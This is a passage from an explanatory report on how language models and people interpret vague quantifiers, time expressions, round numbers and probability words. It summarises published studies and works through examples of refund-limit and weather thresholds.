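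To find where the reading changed, the researchers stopped the models partway through their reasoning and made them answer. Compared with no thinking, Qwen3-8B was more likely to infer "not all" when limited to 128 tokens of thinking (a token is a word or part of a word), and less likely when limited to 1,024. The models often considered the ordinary reading early on, then rejected it after checking what "some" strictly implies. PRESQUE does roughly the opposite, starting from a literal reading and then allowing for the speaker's choice of words.

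The effect isn't universal. Thinking made two versions of DeepSeek-V4 more likely to infer "not all". It did the same for Claude Sonnet 4.6 with yes-or-no questions, but made that model less likely to infer it when there were three options. Thinking also helped many models understand indirect answers and figures of speech, so turning it off could cause other mistakes. In the boots example, a shop would do better to ask whether every pair was damaged, and to test its model with the same amount of thinking it will use for real customers.

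## Time expressions and approximate numbers

A quantifier such as "most" always describes a share between 0% and 100%. "Recently" has no such limits and can mean an hour ago or a year ago, depending on what happened. Numbers can be uncertain too, because people round them without saying so. A customer who writes "30 days ago" may have counted the days or may mean about a month.

### Why time is harder

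Someone who recently had a haircut probably had it in the last few weeks, but someone who recently moved house may have moved last spring. Kenneweg and colleagues built a model of words like "recently" from 16,800 ratings. Following earlier research, they link such differences to how long an event lasts and how often it happens.

What a phrase covers also depends on when it is used. If a customer writes on 3 November that they bought boots "last month", the purchase is 3 to 33 days old, and 28 of October's 31 days fall inside a 30-day window. On 30 November the same words mean 30 to 60 days ago, and only a purchase on 31 October falls inside the window.

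A system that stores customers' messages also has to store the date of each message. *DyadMem* (2026), a test of AI agents' long-term memory, requires agents to convert "yesterday" into a calendar date if they know when the conversation took place. They may leave "recently" or "a while back" unchanged when nothing shows the date. This avoids invented dates, but a note such as "bought boots recently" becomes misleading after two months unless the agent can see when it was written.

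The choice of unit also affects the margin, as with "about a month" and "about five weeks". "A few weeks ago" leaves even the number of weeks open. If "a few" can mean three, four or five, the boots are 21, 28 or 35 days old, and only 35 days is late. Converting the phrase to a single date loses this range. *Leveraging Generative Large Language Models for Temporal Relation Extraction* uses language models to turn phrases like "three weeks ago" in French medical notes into exact dates, counting back from the date of the report. The exact date doesn't show that the doctor may have meant 19 or 24 days.

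Arithmetic is a smaller problem. In *Can Agents Keep Up with Time?* (2026), three of five models correctly answered all 70 questions that gave them explicit dates, including 14 about 30-day intervals, and a fourth missed one. But models don't always use this skill unprompted. In one condition of the main experiment, which resumed a conversation after a long break, 73 of 124 replies still treated an event as upcoming 30 or 120 days after it happened.

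Some tests also accept small errors. LongMemEval, a memory test for chat assistants, accepts 19 days when the right answer is 18, according to the grading instructions reprinted in *Beyond Dialogue Time* (2026). A one-day error rarely matters in conversation, but it can make a purchase from 31 days ago appear to meet a 30-day limit.

### A model of "just" and "recently"

Kenneweg and colleagues call their model factorized because it separates the event from the word. The event part converts the elapsed time t into a number between 0.5 and 1:

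P_event(t) = ½ [1 + erf(t / (√2 σ_event))]

Here erf is the error function, which gives areas under a bell curve. The result is 0.5 at the moment of the event and approaches 1 as time passes. The researchers interpret it as the probability that people would say the event happened before now. How quickly this probability rises depends on σ_event, the event's timescale, which is about 16 hours for brushing teeth and over four years for a marriage.

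The word part takes that number, x, and measures how well the word fits:

P_word(x) = exp(−½ ((x − μ_word) / σ_word)²)

Each expression has its own centre μ and width σ, which stay the same for every event. For "recently" they are 0.45 and 0.09, and for "a long time ago" they are 1.00 and 0.23. The researchers chose all these values together to match the ratings as closely as possible.

For example, suppose someone returned from a vacation one month (43,800 minutes) ago. The timescale for vacations is 396,579 minutes, and the event part gives 0.544. This is 0.094 above the centre for "recently", or 1.04 times its width, so the word part gives exp(−½ × 1.04²), or about 0.58. "Recently" fits the vacation moderately well. The same calculation for all six events gives:

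| Event | Fit of "recently" after one month | Time until the fit drops to 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Brushing teeth | 0.00 | 2 hours |
| Birthday | 0.50 | 31 days |
| Vacation | 0.58 | 39 days |
| Sabbatical | 0.73 | 78 days |
| Year abroad | 0.78 | 121 days |
| Marriage | 0.82 | 228 days |

On average, the model's predictions were 0.20 away from individual ratings on a scale from 0 to 1. Some of that error is unavoidable, because people who rated the same sentence disagreed. Fitting a separate curve to each of the 24 pairs of word and event gave the same average error. The simpler model needs only one new timescale for each new event, though finding that timescale takes another survey. The model was least accurate for "some time ago", with an average error of 0.28.

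To turn these fits into the probability of each time given the word, the shop again needs a prior. Suppose purchases from 0 to 60 days old are equally common among return requests. The probability that a "recent" purchase is more than 30 days old is then 0.34 if people use "recently" for boots as they do for birthdays, 0.38 if they use it as they do for vacations, and only 0.49 even if they use it as they do for marriages. All three values are well inside the review band from the earlier example, so the shop could refer these cases for review without knowing the exact timescale. The result would be different for something people buy every day, such as coffee, where "recently" might mean a few hours.

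*Question Answering over Linked Data with Vague Temporal Adverbials* (Schmidt, Kenneweg and colleagues, 2025) describes another system, which uses the same model to give yes-or-no answers. It counts a word as applying when its fit is at least 0.6. Someone has "just" eaten if the meal ended no more than 140 minutes ago, and ate "a long time ago" if it ended at least 62,545 minutes (about 43 days) ago. For events that weren't surveyed, the system uses one timescale for daily events that last minutes and another for those that last hours.

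This brings back sharp cutoffs, since a meal 141 minutes ago no longer counts as "just" eaten. The system gave exactly the expected answer to 85% to 91% of questions. But Schmidt and colleagues used the same model of word meaning to generate the expected answers, so the score mainly shows that the system wrote correct database queries, not that people would agree with the 140-minute cutoff.

### TRAVELER and vague questions about events

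A language model has no such table of timescales and has to judge for itself what "recently" covers. Kenneweg, Deigmöller and colleagues (2025), in *TRAVELER*, tested this with 3,300 questions about invented household events, such as Tom eating risotto in the kitchen. Each prompt gave the current date and a list of 5 to 100 events with their dates and times. The questions referred to time in three ways:

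- Explicitly, as in "on 2023-09-29" or "in the year 2023".
- Implicitly, as in "yesterday" or "last month", which have exact answers once the current date is known.
- Vaguely, with "just", "recently", "some time ago" or "a long time ago".

To score the vague answers, the researchers surveyed 50 English speakers for each of seven types of event and took the median rating of how well each phrase fitted each elapsed time. In one example, Tom ate risotto two hours ago and also a week ago, and the question is whether he ate it "a long time ago". The phrase fits the recent meal to degree 0 and the earlier one to degree 0.75. The probability that it fits at least one meal is 1 − (1 − 0) × (1 − 0.75), or 0.75. A model scores 0.75 points for answering yes and 0.25 for answering no.

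All four models scored lowest on vague questions:

| Reference to time | Gemma 7B | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 70B | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit | 84% | 75% | 92% | 84% |
| Implicit | 34% | 58% | 74% | 64% |
| Vague | 26% | 45% | 41% | 42% |

The gap between vague and explicit questions exaggerates the difficulty of vague words, because even a model that always chose the better answer would earn only 0.75 in the risotto example, though it would earn at least 0.5 on every yes-or-no question. The vague scores also include harder questions, such as who did something or how often, so they don't show how well the models would do on yes-or-no policy questions. The larger models were much better than Llama 3 8B at implicit questions but no better at vague ones.

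Lengthening the list from 5 to 100 events lowered accuracy by 10 to 18 percentage points for explicit questions, 29 to 39 for implicit ones and 19 to 34 for vague ones. Some of the failures therefore came from searching a long list rather than from misunderstanding a word. A shop can avoid much of this problem by giving the model only the relevant order.

The survey covered periods of up to two days for "just" and "recently", and up to a week for the other phrases, although the events stretched over nine months. So *TRAVELER* provides little evidence about "recently" near a 30-day limit, and it doesn't include "a few weeks ago". The models it tested are also old. There seems to be no published test of 2026 models on vague time expressions, so it's unclear how much today's models have improved.

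### Round numbers and sharp ones

If someone says a kettle cost $50, most listeners would accept that it cost $49 or $52, but if they say $51, listeners expect that exact price. Linguists call the looser reading of round numbers the pragmatic halo. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) explains that speakers round for simplicity, or because they don't know the exact value. Saying that a $50 kettle cost $52, however, can seem misleading because it implies a precision the speaker doesn't have.

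*Non-literal Understanding of Number Words by Language Models* (Tsvilodub, Fränken and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models make this distinction. The researchers told GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro that someone had bought a kettle, a watch or a laptop and said, for example, "It cost $51". The models then estimated how likely each of a range of prices was to be the actual price. The researchers compared these estimates with people's answers from a 2014 experiment by Kao and colleagues.

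The halo is the probability of the exact price stated minus the probability of nearby prices, within $3. People showed a small preference for reading sharp numbers as exact. The models showed a large preference for reading round numbers as exact. For example, they would be more confident that "$50" meant exactly $50 than that "$51" meant exactly $51.

The models' estimates of how common different prices were correlated with people's estimates at 0.89 to 0.93. When the researchers put the models' estimates into a formula for how listeners reason about a speaker's goals, its predictions had correlations above 0.9 with people's interpretations. The researchers concluded that the models had the right background knowledge but didn't apply it when interpreting a sentence.

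They then tried several ways of structuring the model's reasoning. Some prompts included a worked example about a toaster that supposedly cost $1,000. In another method, a program got separate probabilities for prices, attitudes and statements from the model, then combined them with the formula. The table shows how closely each method's results correlated with people's answers.

| Method | GPT-4o-mini | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
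|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 0.41 | 0.53 | 0.37 |
| Example about the speaker's goals | 0.47 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| Example about usual prices | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.77 |
| Example with both | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| Separate estimates combined by a program | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.76 |

Reminding the models to think about usual prices helped more than the full reasoning example did. The program's results support having a model estimate the parts of a problem and then combining them in code, as in the crossing probability for the boots.

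It is less clear that any of these methods got models to read round numbers as approximate. The correlations also cover hyperbole, such as saying that a kettle cost $10,000, and the toaster example is about hyperbole rather than rounding. A model could therefore improve its score by learning that toasters don't cost $1,000, while still taking "$50" too literally.

### Newer models and numbers

*CogGym* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 50 models released up to April 2026 on 258 psychology experiments, including this one on prices. Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers explained 39% of the variation in people's average answers, while those of a new group of 30 people explained 79%. Gemini 3.1 Pro's result corresponds to a correlation of about 0.62, compared with 0.37 for Gemini 1.5 Pro when asked directly. The comparison between the two models is rough because the prompts differed, but it suggests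 progress, though a considerable gap between model and human answers remains.

One of the largest disagreements was about a laptop whose owner said "It cost $51". People gave the literal price a probability of about 19% and spread the rest over prices such as $500 and $1,000. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave $51 a probability of 100% in every run, and GPT-5.2 gave it about 80% on average. Claude Opus 4.7 gave it 90% to 95% in half its runs and rated all prices equally in the other half.

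Wu and colleagues chose this case because the disagreement was extreme. It also provides little evidence about the halo, since $51 is a sharp number and people probably doubted it because laptops cost more. But it shows that some recent models can take a stated number almost at face value even when it is implausible.

When the researchers asked a model the same question repeatedly, its answers varied less than people's. Across the experiments, Gemini 3.1 Pro showed 38% of the human variability and Claude Opus showed 10%. Asking the model to predict the spread of people's answers worked better. For Gemini 3.1 Pro on text experiments, the median distance from people's distribution fell from 0.29 to 0.11, where 0 is a perfect match. A shop that wants to know the range customers mean by "about 50" should therefore ask the model for a distribution instead of asking for a number ten times.

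People also judge speakers by how precisely they talk. In an experiment described in *Social Meaning in Large Language Models* (Mühlenbernd, 2026), 371 people rated speakers who gave exact or approximate numbers. For example, a speaker told an insurance agent or a friend that a bicycle cost "$500" or "about $500". People rated the speakers who left out "about" as more competent, and the difference was larger when the situation called for precision, as an insurance claim does.

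GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro reproduced the direction of all ten effects found in people, but not their strength. The size of the models' effects differed from people's by an average of 39% for GPT, 54% for Claude and 148% for Gemini. Asking the models to consider what the speaker knew and why they chose those words reduced the error to 31% for Claude and 85% for Gemini, but left GPT's almost unchanged. The results suggest that a model handling claims could judge an honest customer too harshly for admitting that a figure is approximate, although the experiment didn't test what price the models inferred from "about $500".

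### A round number in the message and in the rule

Policies and customers tend to use the same round numbers. A shop sets an exact limit of 30 days because 30 is easy to remember, and a customer whose boots are 28 or 33 days old may round to "30 days" for the same reason. Rounded reports therefore cluster at the limit, where a small error can change the decision.

If a program just compares the two numbers, it refunds the customer who rounded 33 days down to 30 and refuses the one who counted carefully and wrote "31 days". A model with the reversed halo would not help, because it would be most certain about "30 days", the report that people would treat as less precise. The halo experiments used prices, so models might behave differently with days, but a shop should test this before relying on the models.

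The share of customers who round determines whether "30 days ago" needs a review. Suppose half the customers who write it have counted correctly, and the other half mean "about a month" and have the crossing probability of 0.45 from the earlier invented example. The overall crossing probability is then 0.23. At the costs in that example, having an employee review the request is cheaper than granting it automatically. The shop should refer these requests for review whenever more than about 28% of these customers round.

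The word "about" in "about 50" indicates that the number is rounded. Suppose a museum gives a discount to groups of 50 or more, and an organiser writes that "about 50" people are coming. The Bayesian calculation used for "about a month", applied to people instead of days, gives a probability of 0.55 that the group qualifies, since exactly 50 is enough. If the organiser had written "52 people", the museum could reasonably treat the number as a count.

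The shop could give the calendar date when the 30-day window began and ask whether the customer bought the boots before or after it. Some customers still won't know, but those who remember buying them just before a holiday, for example, can answer without estimating a number of days.

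## Words for probability

Suppose an outdoor festival must move its concerts indoors if the chance of a thunderstorm is above 30%, and the forecaster writes that storms are "unlikely". The crossing probability is then the chance that the forecaster's own estimate was above 30%. Unlike a vague purchase date, which can be checked against a receipt, this estimate can't be checked against the weather, because a storm can follow a forecast of 10% or of 40%. Psychologists have asked people what such words mean since at least 1967, so tests of language models have a much better human baseline here than for "recently" or "a few weeks ago".

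### Kent's scale and people's averages

In March 1951, US intelligence officers wrote that an attack on Yugoslavia "should be considered a serious possibility". Sherman Kent recalls in his 1964 essay *Words of Estimative Probability* that he had meant a chance of about 65%, while a State Department official had taken the phrase to mean much less. Kent then asked the colleagues who had approved the wording what odds they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

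He responded by proposing a scale:

| Phrase | Central value | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 93% | 87–99% |
| Probable | 75% | 63–87% |
| Chances about even | 50% | 40–60% |
| Probably not | 30% | 20–40% |
| Almost certainly not | 7% | 2–12% |

Kent treats "unlikely" as a synonym for "probably not". The festival's 30% limit falls in the middle of the range he gives those terms, so a forecast of "unlikely" would leave the decision open even if the forecaster followed his scale exactly. To settle the decision in advance, the festival would need a scale with a boundary at 30%.

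Kent left "possible" off the scale. He wanted to reserve it for events that are neither certain nor impossible but whose odds nobody can estimate. He admitted that people also use it for low chances, "anywhere below 40 or 30 or 20 percent". Colleagues he called "poets" objected that the scheme gave language a false precision, and he dropped the idea of printing the scale in every intelligence estimate.

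Later researchers measured what people mean by these words instead of prescribing meanings. *Quantifying Probabilistic Expressions* (Mosteller and Youtz, 1990) collected the average probabilities that students, doctors, science writers and others gave to 52 expressions in 20 studies. Most averages varied only modestly between studies, but "possible" meant distinctly different things to different people. Adding "very" roughly halved the distance to the nearer end of the scale, so if "likely" means 70%, "very likely" means about 85%, and if "unlikely" means 20%, "very unlikely" means about 10%.

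The average interpretation of a probability word is less useful for reading a message from one forecaster. Vogel, Appelbaum and colleagues (2022), in *The Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities*, pooled 21 studies of 35 expressions and found that interpretations of 29 of the expressions differed significantly between studies. They cite earlier work in which individual interpretations of "likely" ranged from 50% to 95%. But each person tends to use the words consistently, so a festival that hires the same forecaster every year could learn what that forecaster means by "unlikely".

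Research reviewed in *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* found that people read the same probability word as a higher chance when the event is more common. When events are equally common, people read the word as a higher chance for the one with more severe consequences. A lightning strike on the stage is rare and severe, so its rarity would lower the chance people read into the word and its severity would raise it.

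### Early language models

Older models barely distinguished between probability words. *Probing neural language models for understanding of words of estimative probability* (Sileo and Moens, 2022) gave models a short scene, such as a man in a white shirt taking a picture, and tested whether they preferred "It is certain that a man takes a picture" to the same sentence with "unlikely". The wrong word always stood for a probability at least 40 percentage points from the correct one. GPT-2 chose correctly 46% of the time and RoBERTa 53%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Human annotators scored about 90%. After training on examples of the task, RoBERTa reached 84%.

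*An Evaluation of Estimative Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (Tang, Shen and Kejriwal, 2024) compared the probabilities that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 gave for 17 expressions with those given by 123 people. The human answers came from the survey behind the University of Illinois' *Perception of Probability Words* (2019), whose respondents were mostly undergraduates. GPT-4's median answer matched people's for "almost certain", "highly likely" and "about even", but differed by 10 percentage points for "unlikely" and 15 for "likely". Its answers differed significantly from people's on 12 of the 17 expressions.

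The language of the prompt could matter more than the choice of model. GPT-4's median for "we doubt" differed by 40 points between English and Chinese prompts, possibly because the usual Chinese verb for "doubt" can also mean "suspect that something is true".

### When the model doubts the claim

A person can find a forecast foolish and still understand how confident the forecaster was. Belem, Kelly and colleagues (2024), in *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans*, tested whether language models can do the same. They began with statements that a reader can't check, such as that Maria believes it is likely that her boss has two pets. They asked 94 people to rate how probable Maria thought this was, from 0 to 100 in steps of five. Each person rated 14 expressions of uncertainty, such as "likely", twice each. Ten models answered the same questions.

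The researchers scored each answer by the share of people who had given the same number. Always choosing the most common number for each expression would score 27.6%. Individual people averaged 17.6%, while Gemini scored 25.4% and GPT-4 scored 24.4%. Seven of the ten models beat the average person, but this measure rewards keeping to the most common answer, so it favours the same narrow range of answers that was a fault in models' readings of "many".

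The researchers then used 60 trivia statements, half true (the nearest planet to the Sun is Mercury) and half false (it is Mars). The question was still what the speaker believed. The six best models gave numbers that were 7 points lower, on average, when the statement was false. The gap was about 6 points for "uncertain" but 49.5 points for "possible". With 400 more statements from school science, every model except the small Gemma 2B showed a significant gap of 6 to 17 points. People's answers also shifted, but much less.

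Some shift is reasonable, because the prior matters here as it did for the boots. Few people think that Mars is the nearest planet, so a listener might guess that someone who calls it "possible" means a low chance. This effect should be largest for words with the widest range of meanings, and it was. But people had the same information and shifted their estimates much less, which suggests that the models were partly reporting their own view of the statement.

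Letting a model's own view of an event affect how it reads probability words is dangerous when the words come from a claimant or witness. Suppose an insurer reopens a case if a witness thinks there is more than a 60% chance that the driver was on the phone, and the witness calls it "likely". A model that finds the story implausible might record "likely" as 50%, and the case would stay closed. Anyone reading the file would then mistake the model's doubt for the witness's. If the insurer also weighed the 50% against other evidence that the story was improbable, the same doubt would count twice. Witnesses to unusual events would suffer most, even when they were right.

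The bias can also appear in ordinary writing. Belem and colleagues gave ChatGPT two similar passages in which scientists called a conclusion "probable". When the conclusion was that human activity is the main driver of climate change, ChatGPT wrote a headline saying that scientists "conclude" this. When the conclusion was that early vaccination is linked to autism, it wrote that a study "suggests" a "possible link". The second headline misreports how confident the scientists in the passage were, though many readers would welcome the weaker wording.

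An insurer could replace the claim with a placeholder, so that the model interpreting the probability word receives only "the witness thinks it is likely that X". A separate step could then judge whether the claim is plausible. Belem and colleagues didn't test this, but the models did better on statements they couldn't check, such as those about pets, which suggests that it would help.

### Nineteen models and eleven expressions

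Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, tested 19 models, including newer ones such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 alongside older and smaller ones. Each model rated each of 11 expressions ten times, giving a single number from 0 to 100. The prompt explained that 0 meant "never", 50 a coin flip and 100 "always", because some models had reversed the scale in preliminary trials. The researchers presented each expression without a speaker or a statement, so their results don't show whether newer models still confuse a speaker's confidence with their own.

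On average, the models ranked the expressions in the same order as the people in Mosteller and Youtz's synthesis. They gave almost exactly the human values for "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". The largest difference was for "possible", which averaged about 51 among models and about 37 among people.

The size of that difference depends on the human benchmark. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* reports a human average of 42% for "possible", which would make the gap 9 points instead of 14. Either gap could change the decision under a rule with a limit of about 45%. An average also describes this word poorly, because people's answers cluster near 0% and near 50%. Those clusters resemble the two uses Kent described, a low chance and a chance that nobody can estimate. The models' average is close to the upper cluster.

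Models also gave somewhat higher numbers than people for most other expressions. The size of this shift follows from the researchers' comparison of opposites. If "likely" and "unlikely" were exact mirror images, their values would add up to 100, but they add up to 85 for people and about 96 for models. The models' two values are therefore about 11 points higher in total, or 5.4 points each on average.

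| Pair of opposites | People's total | Models' total | Average shift per expression |
|---|---|---|---|
| impossible, certain | 98 | 99.9 | 1.0 |
| very unlikely, very likely | 93 | 95.7 | 1.4 |
| improbable, probable | 84 | 91.3 | 3.6 |
| unlikely, likely | 85 | 95.7 | 5.4 |

The evidence that negative expressions such as "unlikely" shift more than positive ones is weak, although the paper's abstract singles them out. The average difference was 2.1 points and the median 0.9. It was at the edge of statistical significance, and it was not significant when models also had to explain their answers. Petridis and colleagues call it suggestive. The upward shift itself is better supported, though part of it could reflect changes in how people use the words, since the human studies date from 1990 or earlier. The researchers also used only one wording of the prompt.

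### What explanations change

In another condition, each model gave a reason of three or four sentences with its number. Repeated answers from the same model then usually varied less, most clearly for "very unlikely". But answers from different models moved further apart, and the upward shift remained. For some smaller models, such as Qwen 14B and Llama 3 8B, answers for "possible" and "probable" moved further from people's answers.

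A model that has to justify its answer may use the same interpretation each time, while another model consistently uses a different one. The cause is uncertain because the prompt listed the number before the reason, so a model that followed this order produced its number before it wrote any explanation.

Explanations made some answers less stable. For "impossible", GPT-5.4 nano sometimes gave a number near zero, sometimes 50, and at least once 90 after reversing the scale. For "almost certain", gpt-oss-20b once answered 1 because it had estimated how often the prompt's text would appear in ordinary writing. A company that stored only that number would record a near-certain event as almost impossible.

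Several of the stronger models, including GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4, also became much less consistent on "possible", though they hardly varied on most other words. This variation may be useful, because it could reflect a real split in the word's meaning that a single forced number hides. Petridis and colleagues had only ten answers per model, so they couldn't test whether the numbers formed two separate groups.

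### From a number to a word and back

The researchers also tested whether each model used the words consistently in both directions. They gave a model a number from 0 to 100 and asked for a word or short phrase that described it. In a separate query, they asked the same model what number that phrase meant. A model that turned 80 into "likely" and "likely" into 70 would have an error of 10. Each model took this test 150 times, five times for each of 30 randomly chosen numbers.

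A model that ignored the phrase and always answered 50 would have an average error of 25. The average difference between two random numbers from 0 to 100, which is 33.3, is therefore too easy a standard for judging a model's average error.

Even a perfectly consistent model makes some error if it uses only a few numbers. With k different answers, it minimizes its average error by dividing the 100-point scale into k equal parts and always giving the midpoint of the part containing the true value. Each part is 100/k wide, and the average distance from its midpoint is a quarter of that width, so the lowest possible average error is 25/k, or 6.25 for a model that uses only four numbers.

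| Model | Different numbers used | Lowest possible error | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 15 | 1.7 | 4.5 |
| GPT-5 | 17 | 1.5 | 4.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 9 | 2.8 | 5.0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 19 | 1.3 | 5.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9 | 2.8 | 6.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15 | 1.7 | 6.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 14 | 1.8 | 6.7 |
| GPT-4o | 14 | 1.8 | 7.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 13 | 1.9 | 7.2 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 17 | 1.5 | 7.6 |
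| gpt-oss-20b | 23 | 1.1 | 8.3 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 15 | 1.7 | 9.0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 12 | 2.1 | 12.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 14 | 1.8 | 15.0 |
| Gemma 4 8B | 20 | 1.3 | 20.7 |
| Qwen 14B | 8 | 3.1 | 26.3 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 10 | 2.5 | 26.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 8 | 3.1 | 27.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 12 | 2.1 | 27.7 |

The last four models did worse than always answering 50. To test whether their answers were related to the starting numbers, the researchers shuffled each model's answers 5,000 times and checked how often the shuffled version did as well. Only Mistral 7B was clearly no better than chance, and Llama 3 8B was borderline. The answers from Qwen 14B and GPT-5.4 nano carried some information despite their large errors. GPT-5.4 nano mainly had trouble turning phrases into numbers, the step the festival needs.

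Larger models generally did better than smaller ones from the same family. Gemma 4's average error was 7.6 for the 26B version and 20.7 for the 8B version, and Claude Haiku's was more than twice that of Opus or Sonnet. The smaller Gemma used about three different phrases in five attempts at the same number, while GPT-5.4 nearly always used the same one. A company that picks a small model to save money on a large volume of messages should test it on probability words first.

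A model can have a low error and still disagree with people about what a word means. If it describes 51% as "possible" and reads "possible" as 51%, it makes no error, even if the person who wrote the word meant 20%. How well such words reflect a model's confidence in its own answers is a separate question. In *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026) found a large mismatch between the two in GPT-4o.

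The round trip resembles a common arrangement in which one model summarises a report and another applies a rule to the summary. If the forecaster wrote "35%" for storms and the first model summarises this as "unlikely", the second may read the word as 25% and keep the festival's concerts outdoors. The summary should keep any number the forecaster gave. If the forecaster gave only a word, the organiser can ask whether the chance is above 30%.

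## Where errors fall relative to the threshold

When a model misreads a word, its decision changes only if the threshold lies between the model's reading and what the speaker meant. For example, the models that Petridis and colleagues tested read "possible" as about 51% on average, while people read it as about 37%. Suppose a festival must move indoors when the chance of a storm is above 40%, and the forecast says a storm is "possible". The average model would move the festival, but the average person wouldn't. With a threshold of 20% both would move it, and with a threshold of 60% neither would.

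Some people use "possible" for chances near zero, which these averages don't show. A model that treats their forecasts as 51% would move the festival under the 20% rule, even though the chance they meant was low enough to keep it outdoors. A word that people use for a wide range of probabilities can therefore cause wrong decisions even at thresholds far from its average.

### Thresholds set by costs and thresholds set by policy

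The same argument applies to estimated probabilities. In *Bellman Language Models*, Vatsa and Eiers (2026) prove that an error in an estimate causes no loss unless a decision threshold lies between the estimate and the truth. Their example is a software test that fails, either because a recent change broke something or because the test is unreliable. Ignoring the failure wastes two hours of a developer's time if the change is at fault, withdrawing the change wastes one hour if it isn't, and asking a person takes 15 minutes either way.

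Given these costs, the system should ask a person to review the change when the probability of a real fault is between 0.125 and 0.75. It should ignore the failure if the probability is below this review band and withdraw the change if it is above. If the system estimates the probability at 0.3 when it is really 0.5, it still asks a person, so the error does no harm. If it estimates 0.8 when the probability is really 0.7, the error is half as large, but the system withdraws a change that a person should have examined.

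Even that mistake wastes little time. At a true probability of 0.7, withdrawing the change loses 18 minutes on average, only three more than asking. The two options lose the same amount of time on average at 0.75, so a wrong choice near that threshold can't waste much.

Small errors can do more harm near a policy limit. A shop might estimate the probability that a return is past its 30-day limit, and review cases where that probability falls within a set band. A small error in the probability near the edge of the band does little harm, but a small error in the number of days near 30 can cost a customer the full refund.

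### Why average error is a poor guide

A company usually has one threshold, and its cases may cluster near it or far from it, so average error may not predict wrong decisions well. It would if thresholds were equally likely to fall anywhere from 0% to 100%, because a reading that was 14 points off would then give the wrong outcome for 14% of them.

Suppose a shop receives 100 return requests. Ninety are for purchases less than two weeks or more than three months old, and ten are for purchases within two days of the 30-day limit. One model misjudges the age of each of the 90 purchases by five days and gets the other ten right. Its average error is 4.5 days, and all its decisions are correct. Another model gets the 90 right but misjudges each of the ten by three days, always across the limit. Its average error is 0.3 days, but it makes ten wrong decisions.

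*Judged in Company* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) had five open models with 4 to 9 billion parameters grade 2,000 items per task in batches of 25. Shuffling the items into new batches changed 11% to 22% of the decisions about harmful comments and students' short answers, well above the share changed by only rewording the instructions or renaming the items' labels.

The models' overall ability to separate good items from bad ones barely changed. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, it stayed within 0.033 of the value measured when the models graded items one at a time. Shuffling raised some scores and lowered others, so the changes largely cancelled out in the average, but a student whose answer went from correct to partly correct still received a lower grade.

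On a third task, predicting star ratings from reviews, shuffling changed the predicted rating for 16% to 21% of reviews but the final decision for only 2.9% to 3.9%, so most of the changes evidently didn't cross the threshold.

Xie and Alanwar also calculate how many decisions a small influence on scores can change. When scores follow a bell curve centred on the threshold, a choice of batch that accounts for 1% of the variance in scores changes 4.5% of decisions. If it accounts for 10%, it changes 14.4%.

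### Misplaced lines, borderline cases and slips

When a model and a person disagree about a case near the threshold, the remedy depends on the cause. The statistical model that Sarafoglou and colleagues built for quantifiers helps to separate three possible causes. It describes how people judge whether a word fits a known amount. Suppose a contract pays out once "most" of the work is done, and an inspection has established the exact share, c. The probability that someone accepts "most" is

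P(yes) = γ + (1 − 2γ) × F(c),

where F(c) is 0 below the person's cutoff β, and 1 − exp(−(c − β)/α) from the cutoff upwards. The vagueness α determines how slowly acceptance rises above the cutoff. The response noise γ is the rate of slips, such as pressing the wrong key.

For illustration, take a cutoff of 50%, a vagueness of 5 percentage points and a slip rate of 4%:

| Share of work finished | Probability of accepting "most" |
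|---|---|
| 40% | 0.04 |
| 52% | 0.34 |
| 60% | 0.84 |
| 90% | 0.96 |

At 40% and 90%, only slips produce the less common answer. At 52%, the word itself is in doubt.

Suppose a language model puts the cutoff for "most" at 60% when people put it at 50%. It will almost always refuse payment at 55%, even though most people would say 55% counts as "most". Asking the model again won't help, but the company can correct the error by moving the cutoff.

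A share of 52% is a borderline case even if the model has the same cutoff as people. People disagree about such cases, and one person may answer differently on different days. More opinions would show how evenly people are split, but not whether the contractor should be paid. To settle that, the company needs a definition or someone with the authority to decide.

Slips can happen at any distance from the cutoff, and a second check will catch many of them. A company that tests its language model only at 52% can't tell whether an error is a slip, the result of a misplaced cutoff, or a borderline case. It also has to test shares far from the cutoff, such as 10% and 90%, where any errors are probably slips.

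Where the cutoff falls depends partly on how researchers define it. Sarafoglou and colleagues place it where people begin to accept the word, so all the vagueness lies above it. Many other statistical models place it where half the answers are yes. Using existing data from 63 people, Sarafoglou and colleagues put the cutoff for "most" at 50% to 51%, while the original analysis put it at about 65%. A contract that paid out at 60% would fall between the two. Denić and Szymanik report another experiment in *Are most and more than half truth-conditionally equivalent?*, where the average cutoff was 53% for "most" and 50% for "more than half". People also slowed down more near their own cutoff for "most", which suggests they were less certain where it was.

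### How stable people's cutoffs are

In two sessions about two weeks apart, the 63 people judged sentences with invented words, such as "Most of the gleerbs are fizzda", against a stated percentage. The group's average cutoff for each of the five quantifiers moved by no more than about one percentage point. Individuals were also fairly consistent, with a correlation between sessions of 0.92 for "most" and 0.55 for "many".

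Sarafoglou and colleagues nevertheless found overwhelming evidence against complete stability. They tested whether every person's cutoff, vagueness and slip rate stayed exactly the same, so even small changes counted as evidence against stability. A one-point shift matters to a company only if many of its cases lie within a point of the cutoff.

Each person also seemed to keep the words in the same order from one session to the next. This finding is less secure, since it reversed when the researchers started from narrower assumptions about the likely values. In a second experiment, 178 people judged the words against both written percentages and pictures of dots. The vagueness of the words and the variation in people's cutoffs both differed between the two formats.

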